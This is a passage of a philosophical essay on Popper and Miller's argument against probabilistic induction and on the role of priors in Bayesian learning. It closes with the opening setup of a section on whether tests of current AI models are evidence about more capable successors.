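Intellectual Mathematics tests the equal-support principle on refuted hypotheses, which had already caused trouble for Gillies. If *e* refutes *h*, the conditional factor "*h* or not *e*" is equivalent to "not *e*". Heads on the first flip lowers the probability of "not *e*" by 1/2, but it lowers the probability that the coin has two tails by only 1/3, from 1/3 to 0. By the principle, the inductive countersupport is 1/2 in both cases. The deductive support for the two-tails hypothesis must then be 1/6, even though the evidence refutes it. Townsend had objected to the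 same 1/6.

The argument arrives at Gillies's division, so it also gives his figures for other hypotheses. The contradiction "the first flip lands both heads and tails" gets deductive support of 1/2 and inductive countersupport of 1/2, which cancel. The hypothesis that an unconnected fair coin lands heads gets inductive countersupport of 1/4, so two coins flipped in different rooms would be inductively dependent.

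The Intellectual Mathematics page presents the case of the refuted hypothesis hesitantly, because the case is so simple that the page's author suspects he has misread the principle. He knows of only one other attempt to refute it, Rodríguez's *On Popper-Miller's Proof of the Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1987), which he finds more complicated. Like Levi's longer paper, it appeared in *Erkenntnis*.

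Popper and Miller could reply that if their measure has absurd results, this discredits the idea it was supposed to measure. They didn't believe in inductive dependence, and they introduced the measure with the words "If there is such a thing as pure inductive dependence at all". But an argument of this kind works only if the opponent accepts its other assumptions. A Bayesian who accepts that equivalent hypotheses have equal posteriors need not accept that the evidence supported them equally. Nor does a Bayesian have to agree that the denial of the evidence is a case free of deduction. If the result is inductive countersupport for a contradiction, it seems more reasonable to give up one of those two assumptions than to give up learning from experience.

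### Deductive dependence

Popper and Miller also wanted a measure that agrees with deductive logic better than ordinary probability does. Someone who regards probability theory as an extension of logic might expect logically independent statements to be probabilistically independent too, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Miller's lecture gives a proof from the 1987 paper that, for any three completely logically independent statements, this expectation fails somewhere unless at least one of them has probability 0 or 1.

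Three separate fair coins illustrate the proof. "The first and second coins land heads" and "the third and second coins land heads" are completely independent, since either can be true or false whatever the other is. Each has probability 1/4, so if they were probabilistically independent, both would be true with probability 1/16. But both are true when all three coins land heads, which has probability 1/8. Logic alone therefore doesn't determine which statements are probabilistically independent, even when the coins don't influence one another.

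Maximal independence doesn't match probabilistic independence either, because apart from extreme cases one maximally independent statement always countersupports the other. Miller proposes to change the measure. The *deductive dependence* of *h* on *e*, which he and Popper introduced in a 1986 paper and which he renamed "contraprobability" in the lecture, is

p(not e | not h).

The idea of deductive dependence comes from contraposition, the rule that *e* entails *h* exactly when "not *h*" entails "not *e*". The ordinary conditional probability p(h|e) measures how close *e* comes to entailing *h*, while deductive dependence measures how close "not *h*" comes to entailing "not *e*". Both are 1 if the entailment holds, but p(h|e) is 0 when *e* refutes *h*, whereas deductive dependence is 0 when *h* and *e* share no content.

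For the two-headed coin, "not *h*" leaves the other two coins, with a total probability of 8/12. In 6/12 of this the first flip lands tails, so the deductive dependence of *h* on *e* is 6/8, or 3/4. The values for some other statements are:

| Statement | Posterior, given *e* | Deductive dependence on *e* |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flip lands heads | 1 | 1 |
| *f*: the second flip lands heads | 5/6 | 5/6 |
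| *h*: the coin has two heads | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| The coin has one of each | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The coin has two tails | 0 | 1/4 |
| If the first flip lands heads, the coin has two heads | 2/3 | 0 |
| The first flip lands tails | 0 | 0 |

These are the shares of content that Popper and Miller's measure gave earlier, when five sixths of *f* turned out to be in *e*. The two-headed hypothesis has content 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The deduced factor has content 1/2 and the conditional factor has the remaining 1/6, so *e* contains three quarters of the hypothesis's content.

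One advantage of the measure as an extension of logic is that the deductive dependence of maximally independent statements is 0 whatever probabilities one assigns, whereas logical independence does not guarantee that one statement leaves the other's probability unchanged. Miller also points out that the converse fails, since the value can be 0 for statements that aren't maximally independent if the cases in which both are false have probability 0. Miller (2016) also applies the measure to conditionals. Many philosophers had hoped to equate the probability of "if *a* then *c*" with the conditional probability of *c* given *a*, until David Lewis proved in 1976 that this works only in trivial cases. Miller shows that replacing probability with deductive dependence avoids the triviality.

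The measure seems less helpful in the dispute about induction. Its values, like those of support, depend on prior probabilities as well as deductive relations, so "deductive dependence" isn't purely deductive. The deductive dependence of *f* on *e* is 5/6 for Ann, who doesn't know which coin she has, and 1/2 for Bob, who knows that he has the ordinary one. In the example where *e* raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.9, the deductive dependence is about 0.99. In the example with the same entailments where *e* lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, it is 0.1.

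The measure also fails to track learning, as a longer run of flips shows. Suppose Ann and Bob have each seen ten heads in a row and are wondering about the eleventh flip.

| | Ann, who doesn't know which coin it is | Bob, who knows it is the ordinary coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the eleventh flip lands heads | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Deductive dependence on the first ten flips | 0.9997 | 0.9990 |

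Ann has become almost certain, while Bob knows he has learned nothing about the next flip. Yet deductive dependence is nearly the same for both. It is high even for Bob because ten heads in a row is very improbable, and so has a great deal of content on Popper's measure, including almost all the content of any statement about the eleventh flip. To tell who has learned something, we would have to compare the deductive dependence with the prior probability that the ten flips wouldn't all be heads, which is 0.6663 for Ann and 0.9990 for Bob. Ann's deductive dependence is higher than this prior probability, and Bob's is equal to it. The difference between the two quantities always has the same sign as ordinary support, and a believer in induction will ask why it should be any less inductive.

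### The strongest and the weakest equivalent

Dunn and Hellman's upside-down argument causes a further problem for the equal-support principle. In *Dualling* (1986), they divided *h* into "*h* and *e*" and "*h* and not *e*". In general the support for these is

s(h and e, e) = (1 − p(e)) × p(h|e)

s(h and not e, e) = −p(h and not e).

The first amount is never negative and the second is never positive.

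In *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction*, Colin Howson replies that these terms aren't support for parts of the hypothesis. This is a good defence of the 1983 argument but a much weaker defence of the 1987 argument, because the equal-support principle lets one replace *h* with any statement equivalent to it given *e*, whether or not that statement is a part of *h*. One such statement is "*h* and *e*". If we use this statement to work out the inductive support and carry the result over to *h*, inductive support is never negative.

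Of all the statements equivalent to *h* given *e*, "*h* and *e*" is the strongest and Popper and Miller's conditional factor is the weakest. If *e* is false, "*h* and *e*" is false and the conditional is true. So "*h* and *e*" gains the most probability from the evidence, the conditional gains the least, and their gains always differ by 1 − p(e). For the prediction *f*, "both flips land heads" gains 5/12 and "if the first flip lands heads, so does the second" loses 1/12, a difference of 1/2.

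Popper and Miller would object that deduction contaminates the gain of "both flips land heads", because that statement entails the evidence. They would be right, but deduction contaminates the conditional's loss in much the same way, since the conditional is true in every case that the evidence rules out. When the first flip lands tails, the prediction *f* is not automatically true, as the conditional is, or automatically false, as "both flips land heads" is. Its probability is 5/6 if the first flip lands heads and 1/6 if it lands tails, and this difference is what Ann can learn about the second flip by looking at the first.

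## Good's replies and other measures of support

I. J. Good wrote against the Popper–Miller argument at least four times between 1984 and 1990. According to Eells's *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, Good's 1984 letter to *Nature* discussed other ways of dividing a hypothesis into two components, and Popper and Miller discussed those divisions in their answer. The existence of other divisions doesn't by itself defeat the argument, since Popper and Miller had a principled reason for choosing theirs. Good published a note, "Probabilistic Induction Is Inevitable," in 1985 and defended Redhead against Gillies in 1987.

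### The suspicious feature

In *A Suspicious Feature of the Popper/Miller Argument*, Good (1990) applied Popper and Miller's reasoning to evidence that counts against a hypothesis. He pointed out that "*h* or *e*" follows from *e* whether *e* supports *h*, refutes it, or is irrelevant to it. So if "*h* or *e*" is a part of *h*, any evidence proves a part of every hypothesis.

Good then asked how Popper and Miller would describe a refutation. If the evidence proves one part of a refuted hypothesis, they ought to say that it refutes only the rest, "*h* or not *e*". He called this an "absurd mode of expression" and doubted that they would use it. For example, heads on the first flip refutes the hypothesis that the coin has two tails. In Popper and Miller's terms, it proves "the coin has two tails or the first flip lands heads" and refutes only the conditional factor, which here amounts to "the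 first flip lands tails".

Intellectual Mathematics replies that this way of talking would make sense if premise 4 were true, as the Euclid example illustrates. It also objects that Good attacked the wrong premise, because the version of the argument that uses premise 4 doesn't need to call "*h* or *e*" a part of anything.

This seems right about refutation, but the page is wrong that unrelated statements *h* and *e* have no informative consequence in common, which would make the deduced factor empty. "The first flip lands heads or an unconnected fair coin does" follows from either half alone, and it is false a quarter of the time.

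The refutation of the two-tailed coin sounds odd mostly because the two factors leave out a prediction. Anyone who believed the coin was two-tailed also expected the second flip to land tails. Heads on the first flip lowers the probability of that from 1/2 to 1/6 but doesn't refute it. Neither factor entails the prediction, so a report of what happened to the factors alone omits it. Pythagoras' theorem is left out of the Euclid example in the same way. Good's feature would be harmless if premise 4 were true, and the problem with premise 4 arises whether the evidence refutes the hypothesis or supports it.

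### What doesn't depend on the measure

Popper and Miller measured support by subtracting the prior from the posterior. Bayesians have proposed many other measures, and a critic might hope that the countersupport disappears on one of them. Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, lists nine and notes that none is standard, but he also gives two requirements that he says every Bayesian accepts.

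The first requirement applies when evidence neither proves nor refutes a statement. Any measure of support must then have a neutral value, and support must be above that value if the evidence raises the statement's probability and below it if the evidence lowers the probability. The requirement applies to the conditional factor whenever p(h|e) is strictly between 0 and 1, because the factor's posterior probability is also p(h|e). The evidence lowers the factor's probability, so it countersupports the factor on every measure that meets the requirement.

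The second requirement, which the philosopher James Joyce calls the weak law of likelihood, concerns the order of two statements. If the evidence is more probable given the first statement than given the second, and less probable given the denial of the first than given the denial of the second, it must support the first statement more. The prediction *f*, that the second flip lands heads, illustrates this:

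| Statement | Probability of *e* if it is true | Probability of *e* if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| *f* or *e* | 6/7 | 0 |
| *f* | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| *f* or not *e* | 5/11 | 1 |

On every measure that satisfies the law, the first flip supports the deduced factor most, *f* less and the conditional factor least. A Bayesian can't avoid this order or the conditional factor's countersupport by switching measures.

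### Where the sum breaks down

The amount of support depends on the measure. Two popular alternatives to the difference are the posterior divided by the prior, and the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true divided by its probability if the statement is false. Both equal 1 when the evidence is neutral.

A two-headed coin is certain to land heads, while a coin drawn from the other two lands heads with probability 1/4, so the Bayes factor for *h* is 4. The Bayes factor is also the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds, so the odds on the two-headed coin rise from 1:2 before the flip to 2:1 after it.

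| Measure | *h* | *h* or *e* | *h* or not *e* | Do the two factors combine to give *h*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior minus prior | +1/3 | +1/2 | −1/6 | Yes, 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 |
| Posterior divided by prior | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | No, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Bayes factor | 4 | Infinite | 0.4 | No, the product isn't finite |

Ratios are multiplied where differences would be added, and the product of the ratios in the second row is too small. The posteriors of the two factors multiply to the posterior of *h*, since one of them is 1. But the product of their priors is always p(h) plus p(e and not h) times p(neither *h* nor *e*). Here the added term is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so the posterior of *h* is divided by 5/12 instead of 4/12.

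The second row also undermines Popper and Miller's explanation of the gain as a deductive surplus minus a loss. The evidence doubles the probability of both the hypothesis and the deduced factor, so their gains are equal on the ratio measure, and there is no surplus for the conditional factor's loss to cancel.

The deduced factor, "*h* or *e*", has an infinite Bayes factor because the denominator, the probability of the evidence if "*h* or *e*" is false, is 0. "*h* or *e*" is false only if *h* and *e* are both false, so the evidence can't occur. This holds for any hypothesis, unless the deduced factor was certain from the start. The deduced factors of "the coin has two tails", "an unconnected coin lands heads" and even "the first flip lands both heads and tails" all have infinite Bayes factors. On this measure, deductive support is all or nothing, as Eells thought.

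The support can't be divided into shares if one value is infinite. If the conditional factor contributes 0.4, neither 0.4 nor any other finite number gives 4 when multiplied by infinity. Taking logarithms, which replaces multiplication with addition, doesn't help, because the support for *h* would have to equal infinity minus a finite amount, which is still infinity. So Gillies can't subtract the support for the deduced factor and look for induction in what remains, because the subtraction no longer gives an answer.

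The sum holds for the plain difference and also for two other measures on Brössel's list, each of which is the difference multiplied by a number that depends only on the evidence. One of them, p(h|e) − p(h|not e), gives 2/3 for the two-headed coin, 1 for the deduced factor and −1/3 for the conditional factor. Few measures have this form, and the Bayes factor is not one of them.

The choice of measure therefore matters much more to Gillies, who needs the sum, than to a defender of premise 4, who needs only the conditional factor's probability to fall.

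### Whether differences are the right measure

Gillies could answer that the difference is the correct measure and the others are mistaken. The case against ratios is fairly good. Let *g* again be the statement that an unconnected fair coin lands heads, and add it to the hypothesis that the drawn coin has two heads. Most people would say that the first flip supports the longer hypothesis less, because the flip has no bearing on *g*.

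| Measure | The coin has two heads | The coin has two heads and *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior minus prior | +1/3 | +1/6 |
| Posterior divided by prior | 2 | 2 |
| Bayes factor | 4 | 2.5 |

The ratio is the same for both, which Brössel mentions as a possible reason to reject it. But the Bayes factor, like the difference, gives the two different values. Branden Fitelson, who drew attention to the problem in 1999, found that many well-known Bayesian arguments were valid only on the difference measure, but he knew of no compelling reason to prefer it to the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Brössel then examined four prominent arguments, including one about the ravens and one about irrelevant additions like *g*, and showed that no single measure makes all four valid. This makes it harder to claim that one measure is uniquely correct.

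Gillies could also limit his target to Bayesians who measure support by differences, as Eells did. That is fair, since one can criticise people on their own terms. But a Bayesian could then avoid the criticism by measuring support differently, without changing any prior or posterior, so the probability of *f* would still rise from 1/2 to 5/6.

### Good's weight of evidence

Good himself preferred the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which he called the *weight of evidence*. Suppose, for simplicity, that the bag holds only the ordinary coin and the two-headed one. A head is twice as probable with the two-headed coin as with the ordinary one, so each head doubles the odds in favor of the two-headed coin and adds the same weight, however many came before. Measured by differences in probability, the first three heads support the two-headed coin by 1/6, 2/15 and 4/45. These amounts shrink because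 the probability cannot exceed 1, even though the third head is as good evidence as the first.

Weight of evidence is a natural measure for adding up separate pieces of evidence about one hypothesis, but Popper and Miller need a measure that adds up the support evidence gives to separate parts of the hypothesis.

In the abstract of *The Interface Between Statistics and Philosophy of Science* (1988), Good put Popper's word "corroboration" in brackets after "weight of evidence". Popper required that a theory that says more can be better corroborated than one that says less, and weight of evidence meets that requirement. "The coin has two heads" says more than "it is one of the two trick coins", yet the first flip has a Bayes factor of 4 for "two heads" and 1 for "trick coin". The difference measure also meets the requirement, giving +1/3 and 0. Popper's argument shows that corroboration isn't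 a probability, but leaves open whether it is a *change* in probability.

### Possibility instead of probability

Martin and colleagues change the measure and also replace probabilities for hypotheses with degrees of possibility. They show that the conditional factor can then gain. They assume no prior information about which hypothesis is true, so in the coin example one has to ignore the fact that the coin was drawn at random and use only the probability that each coin gives to each result.

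The calculation has four steps:

1. For each coin and each result, take the probability that the coin gives to the result and divide it by the highest probability that any of the coins gives to it. This *relative likelihood* compares the coin with the best available explanation of the result.
2. Once a result is in, ask how probable it was, if a given coin was the one flipped, to get a result with a relative likelihood no higher than the actual one. The answer is that coin's possibility. Statisticians will recognise it as a p-value.
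3. The possibility of a broader hypothesis is that of the most possible coin it covers.
4. The *lower probability* of a hypothesis is 1 minus the possibility of its denial.

Before the evidence, every hypothesis about the coin has a lower probability of 0. A hypothesis's lower probability rises only if the evidence makes every coin it excludes less than fully possible.

After one head, the lower probability that the coin has two heads is still 0. The ordinary coin has a relative likelihood of 1/2 for either result, so neither fits it worse than the other, and its possibility stays at 1. After two heads in a row, its possibility falls to 1/2. Its relative likelihood is 1/4 for two heads and for two tails, but 1 for the mixed results, because no other coin can produce them, and the ordinary coin has a total probability of 1/2 of giving two heads or two tails. The two-tailed coin has possibility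 0, so the lower probability that the coin has two heads rises to 1/2. Ten heads in a row would raise it to 511/512.

Popper and Miller's conditional factor is now "if both flips land heads, the coin has two heads". This statement concerns both the flips and the coin, which have no joint probabilities without priors. Martin and colleagues therefore wait for the evidence and then identify which coins would make the statement true. Once both flips have landed heads, only the two-headed coin does, so the conditional gets the same lower probability as the hypothesis, 1/2. They count this as the gain that Popper and Miller had shown to be impossible for a Bayesian. With ordinary probabilities, the probability of the same conditional falls from 11/12 to 4/5.

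Both methods give the conditional the same final probability as the hypothesis and differ only in where they start it. Starting it at 0 is hard to justify. The conditional is false only if the coin is ordinary and lands heads twice. An ordinary coin does this with probability 1/4, so whichever coin is in use, the conditional has a probability of at least 3/4 before any flips. If it starts at this minimum, it falls to 1/2.

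The same thing happens with any hypothesis that each coin either makes true or makes false. A coin's possibility includes the probability of the actual result under that coin, so the possibility can't be lower than that probability. The final value of the conditional therefore can't be higher than the minimum that the coins guaranteed beforehand. With ten heads, it falls from 1023/1024 to 1022/1024. Martin and colleagues could answer that, in a framework without joint probabilities, the conditional has no value before the evidence. But then it had no earlier value to rise from, so a positive final value isn't a gain in Popper and Miller's sense.

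The hypothesis itself does gain support, and without any prior, but the method has limitations. This version doesn't use background knowledge, such as the fact that the three coins were equally likely, and Martin and colleagues describe the extension to real prior information as work in progress. Possibilities also don't add as probabilities do, because the possibility of "one or the other" is just the larger of the two. They regard this as an advantage, since nobody can then build up strong support for a hypothesis by combining many poor explanations.

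They also give up the *likelihood principle*, according to which only the probabilities of the result that occurred should matter. Suppose the person watching the two flips was only going to write down whether both landed heads. Two tails would then no longer count as a separate result. The possibility of the ordinary coin would drop from 1/2 to 1/4, and the lower probability that the coin has two heads would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, although the coin landed heads twice in either case. The statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that methods like this can reject a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results that never happened. Martin and colleagues accept this dependence on results that didn't occur because, in their view, one can't judge how badly a result fits a hypothesis without considering what else might have happened.

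In return, they get a guarantee about errors. Whichever coin is in use, the chance that its possibility is 0.05 or lower is at most 5 per cent, and the same holds for any other threshold. Someone who discards hypotheses with a low possibility will therefore seldom discard a true one. Martin and colleagues connect this with Popper's view that we learn from experience by rejecting hypotheses.

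## What prior probabilities contribute to learning from experience

When a coin drawn from the bag of three lands heads, the probability that the second flip lands heads rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The axioms of probability don't require this increase. They also allow the probability to stay the same or fall.

### The same observation under three priors

In the first case, the coin comes from the bag, as before. In the second, everybody knows it is the ordinary coin. In the third, somebody shuffles two cards, one marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and turns them over one after the other. In each case, *e* is the proposition that the first result is heads, and *f* is the proposition that the second is heads. Both start with a probability of 1/2.

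| Set-up | *f* before and after *e* | Support for *f* | Support for "*f* or *e*" | Support for "*f* or not *e*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown coin from the bag | 1/2 to 5/6 | +1/3 | +5/12 | −1/12 |
| Ordinary coin | 1/2 to 1/2 | 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Two cards | 1/2 to 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

The last column is for Popper and Miller's conditional factor. Depending on the prior, the observer becomes more confident of a second head, less confident, or neither, but the factor's probability falls every time.

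The cards are an extreme case, because the first head makes a second impossible. In the earlier example with two white and two black balls, drawing a white ball only made a second one less probable. A gambler who thinks that tails is "due" after heads has the same sort of prior about a coin. Most people would call that foolish, but it doesn't violate any axiom.

### Why an unknown coin teaches more than a familiar one

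Let *q* be the coin's chance of landing heads, which is 0, 1/2 or 1 for the coins in the bag. If we knew which coin it was, the flips would be independent and the probability of two heads would be *q*². Since we don't know, p(e) and p(f) are both the average of *q* over the three coins, and p(e and f) is the average of *q*². The support for *f* is therefore

s(f,e) = [average of q² − (average of q)²] / average of q.

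The expression in square brackets is the *variance* of *q*, which measures how spread out its possible values are. For the bag, the variance is 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6, and dividing by 1/2 gives +1/3, as before. For the ordinary coin, *q* has only one possible value, so the variance is zero and the first flip gives no information about the second.

A variance can't be negative, so in this kind of set-up one head never makes another less probable. This doesn't prove that induction works, because the derivation relies on *q* being the same on both flips. That amounts to assuming that the unobserved flip resembles the observed one in the respect that matters, and Hume asked what could justify such an assumption. The assumption fails for the cards, since turning one over changes which cards are left.

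### Carnap's two methods

Carnap hoped that logical analysis could narrow down the choice of prior. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) compares two candidates, using four balls drawn from an urn, each either black or white. Method I gives each of the sixteen possible colour sequences a probability of 1/16. Method II gives each possible number of black balls, from zero to four, a probability of 1/5, then divides that probability equally among the sequences with that number. Only one sequence is all black, so it gets the whole 1/5, while each of the six sequences with two black balls gets 1/30.

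Suppose the first three balls are black. Two sequences remain possible, one ending in a black ball and one in a white ball. Method I gives them equal prior probabilities, so the probability that the fourth ball is black is still 1/2. Method II gives them prior probabilities of 1/5 and 1/20, so the probability rises to 4/5. If the first three balls are instead black, white and black, the probability that the fourth is black is 1/2 under Method I and 3/5 under Method II.

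Carnap shows in *On Inductive Logic* that anyone who adopted Method I would never let past experience influence their expectations. After a hundred observations, the probability that the next case has the property is still 1/2, whether all hundred had it or none did. Method I nevertheless seems the more natural way to express ignorance, and Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein both proposed it, as did John Maynard Keynes in one chapter of his book on probability.

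Popper likewise argued that, without any information, we must treat the instances of a law as independent, because anything else would covertly assume a principle of induction. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, replies that independence is just as much an assumption. If saying that one head makes another more probable is a claim about the world, so is saying that it makes no difference. This seems right. Before anyone has drawn a ball, Method I gives a probability of more than 99.99 per cent that a hundred draws will include between 30 and 70 black ones, which is a strong prediction to make without any information about the urn.

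Carnap preferred Method II because it follows the principle of learning from experience. Other things being equal, the more often an event has happened under similar circumstances, the more probable we should think it is next time. He later found infinitely many methods that follow this principle. He also admitted, in *On Inductive Logic*, that nothing in the definition of his preferred measure justifies choosing it, and that only its consequences can. Choosing a prior by its consequences is sensible for practical purposes, but it can't answer Hume, because we would be choosing the prior for giving the inductive results that Hume wanted justified.

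Method II also depends on how we classify the balls. If we classify them as blue or white, the probability that all four are white is 1/5. If we distinguish dark blue from light blue, it drops to 1/15. Carnap avoided the contradiction by applying the method only to the finest classification that matters in a given investigation, but someone still has to choose that classification.

### Laplace's rule of succession

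Method II is essentially the *rule of succession*, the general form of Laplace's calculation about the gambler and the urn. If *s* out of *n* trials have been successes, the probability that the next one is a success is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If three draws produce three black balls, as in Carnap's example, the rule of succession gives a probability of 4/5 that the next ball will be black. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, that the trials are independent once that chance is fixed, and that every value of the chance between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the outset.

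If each trial has chance *q* of success, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *q* to the power *n*. Averaged uniformly over all values of *q* from 0 to 1, this is 1/(n + 1). The average for *n* + 1 successes is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability of one more success after *n* in a row, (n + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. As Martin and colleagues report, he counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. So Laplace didn't think the count alone was the best evidence about tomorrow.

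Treating every chance as equally probable isn't the only way to express ignorance, either. Harold Jeffreys recommended a prior that gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1. The table compares several priors, all of which give the first flip a probability of 1/2:

| Prior for the coin's chance of heads | Variance | Probability of a second head after one head |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
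| Laplace: every value equally probable | 1/12 | 2/3 |
| Jeffreys: more weight near 0 and 1 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| The bag of three coins | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Only the two trick coins, equally probable | 1/4 | 1 |

Martin and colleagues want to do without priors, partly because two priors that are both supposed to represent ignorance can disagree about the same data. The disagreement between Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors fades as data accumulate. After a hundred heads in a row, they give the next head a probability of 0.990 and 0.995. Howson explains that with enough data the exact shape of the prior hardly matters, as long as it doesn't give zero probability to the chances near the observed frequency. The prior in the first row gives those chances zero probability, so even after a hundred heads the probability of another head is still 1/2.

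Popper also argued that universal laws have a prior probability of zero. Laplace's prior does give zero probability to "this coin will always land heads", but under that prior each head still raises the probability that the next toss will land heads.

### White swans and fixed odds

Popper's other argument from the 1981 addendum is separate from the theorem with Miller, and it goes straight to the role of priors. Let *h*₁ be "all swans are white" and *h*₂ be "swans are white here and black everywhere else". Both entail the evidence *e*, that all the swans observed here are white. The posterior of a hypothesis that entails the evidence is its prior divided by p(e), so

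p(h₁|e) / p(h₂|e) = [p(h₁)/p(e)] / [p(h₂)/p(e)] = p(h₁) / p(h₂).

If the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start, they are still equally probable after we observe a million white swans. Both may have become more probable, because the observations refuted other hypotheses. Popper called this result "shattering". *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* concludes from it that people can't discover general laws through the calculus of probability, and so must discover them in some other way.

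The proof is correct, and a Bayesian should accept that only the prior can favour *h*₁ here. But the proof applies only to hypotheses that give the evidence the same probability. Evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. The hypothesis that a coin is two-headed entails heads, while the hypothesis that it is ordinary gives heads a probability of 1/2, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. Ten heads in a row raise those odds from 1:1 to 1024:1.

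Howson describes this as how finite data can bear on claims about chances, even though such claims entail nothing about any finite run of flips. For example, getting 60 heads in 100 flips multiplies the odds that the chance of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.5 by about 7.5. Getting 600 heads in 1,000 flips multiplies those odds by more than 500 million.

*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* anticipates this reply and answers that a hypothesis which doesn't entail its instances isn't a general law. That requirement would exclude much of science. Howson points out that, because of measurement error, even a deterministic theory in effect gives only probabilities for instrument readings. Evidence can therefore favour one law over another, provided they disagree about what we should have observed. But it can't favour *h*₁ over *h*₂ until someone observes swans elsewhere.

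### Coins that switch

The three-coin example leaves out hypotheses like *h*₂. We can include them by adding two mechanical coins to the bag, one that lands heads first and tails second, and one that does the reverse. Somebody draws one of the five coins at random, and the first flip lands heads. This again doubles the odds of the two-headed coin against the ordinary one, but it also doubles the odds of the heads-then-tails coin against the ordinary one. The two-headed coin and the heads-then-tails coin now each have a probability of 2/5, and the ordinary coin has 1/5. The probability of a second head is 2/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/2, the same as before the flip.

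The whole rise to 5/6 therefore depended on leaving the switching coins out of the bag. That was reasonable, since we know from experience of other coins that coins don't behave like that, but the first flip contributed nothing to that knowledge.

Adding rivals of this kind doesn't always prevent learning. Suppose "this coin always lands heads" has a prior of only 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent is divided among hypotheses that the coin lands heads for a certain number of flips and tails ever after. Half of it goes to a switch after one flip, a quarter to a switch after two, and so on. Ten heads in a row refute every hypothesis with an earlier switch and raise the probability of "always heads" to 84 per cent. Twenty heads raise it to 99.98 per cent. During these flips, the odds between "always heads" and a switch after thirty flips stay the same. Popper's argument rules out a change in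 those odds, but a law can still become nearly certain.

Howson proves a general version of this for Nelson Goodman's "grue" hypotheses, on which emeralds are green up to some date and blue afterwards. If the law that all emeralds are green and these rivals all have positive priors, the law eventually becomes more probable than any of the rivals. The rivals' probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so those that switch very late must have very little probability in total.

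But Howson doesn't think that this refutes Hume. There are as many endless sequences of heads and tails as there are real numbers, and a probability measure can give a positive value to only countably many of them, meaning no more than we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. "Always heads" gained support because somebody had given it a positive prior probability. A person who instead gave that probability to "heads a thousand times, then always tails" would treat the same heads as support for that sequence, and would confidently expect tails after the thousandth head.

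### Whether a prior needs a justification

Howson concludes that Hume was right, but that there are still sound inductive arguments. He compares them with valid deductions, which guarantee their conclusions only if the premises are true, and nobody blames logic for not supplying the premises. A Bayesian inference has the prior among its premises, and the axioms ensure that the conclusion is consistent with it. In his words, "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out", where a synthetic judgement is one about how the world is. The probability of 5/6 for a second head follows from what was in the bag, but the calculation doesn't show why we should think that the bag held those coins, or that coins keep their faces.

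Norton thinks there is an answer, and that philosophers missed it by looking for one rule to cover all inductions. On his *material theory of induction*, some fact about an inference's own subject justifies it. Darwin's argument from pigeon breeding to natural selection, for example, is good because pigeons and wild animals both have heritable traits that can affect survival, not because it follows a general rule for analogies.

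The material theory fits the three set-ups well. Observers of the coin and of the cards both see heads first, but they rightly expect different things next, because flipping a coin leaves its faces unchanged, while drawing a card removes it from the pack. A Bayesian would use the same facts to choose a prior.

These facts also go beyond what anyone has observed, so they too need inductive support. Norton replies that other facts provide it, and that in a mature science the result is a tangled network with no master principle. He argues that Hume's circle doesn't arise here because it requires a single principle that has to justify itself. A sceptic can still ask what justifies the whole network, since every fact in it that goes beyond observation depends on others that also do. Norton denies that this mutual support is harmful, and has defended the claim at book length. He gives the better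 description of how a scientist would defend a particular prediction, but Howson's concession seems hard to avoid when answering someone who doubts all such facts together.

Critical rationalists, as Popper's followers call themselves, reply that science doesn't need a licence of either sort. Howson quotes Miller, who concedes that the evidence equally supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green". Miller says that a hypothesis's truth matters, not its support, and that we all know the grue hypothesis is false. Howson asks how we know that. The physicist David Deutsch rejects such hypotheses because they postulate an exception without explaining it. That is a good reason to take them less seriously, but a Bayesian could express it by giving them a low prior.

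Popper's own measure of corroboration also fails to distinguish "all swans are white" from "white here, black elsewhere". Howson points out that the measure depends on a hypothesis only through the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis. This probability is 1 for both hypotheses, so white swans here corroborate them equally. The argument that Popper found shattering for Bayesians therefore applies to his alternative as well.

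Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, argues that critical rationalism either has no solution to Hume's problem or brings induction back. He takes Miller to represent the first option and Alan Musgrave, another follower of Popper, the second. Hume asked whether it is *reasonable to believe* something about unobserved cases. Schramm thinks Popper replaced this question with one about which statements follow from which, and that nobody had ever disputed the answer to the new question.

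Miller could accept the first option without difficulty. If nobody can have what Hume asked for, science may as well go on guessing and testing, and looking at one swan elsewhere will refute either "all swans are white" or its rival. This works when the test comes before the decision, but someone who has seen ten heads and must bet on the eleventh flip can't wait for it to land. The hypothesis that the coin is two-headed has survived every test so far, and so has the hypothesis that it switches to tails after ten flips. Anyone who bets on heads has chosen between these hypotheses on some ground other than those ten flips, just as a Bayesian does in choosing a prior.

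## Whether present AI models are evidence about future ones

Companies can test only the AI models they have, but they also want to know how more capable successors will behave. Let *e* now be the statement that the tested models have some property P, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack, and let *f* be the statement that a later, more capable model has P too.

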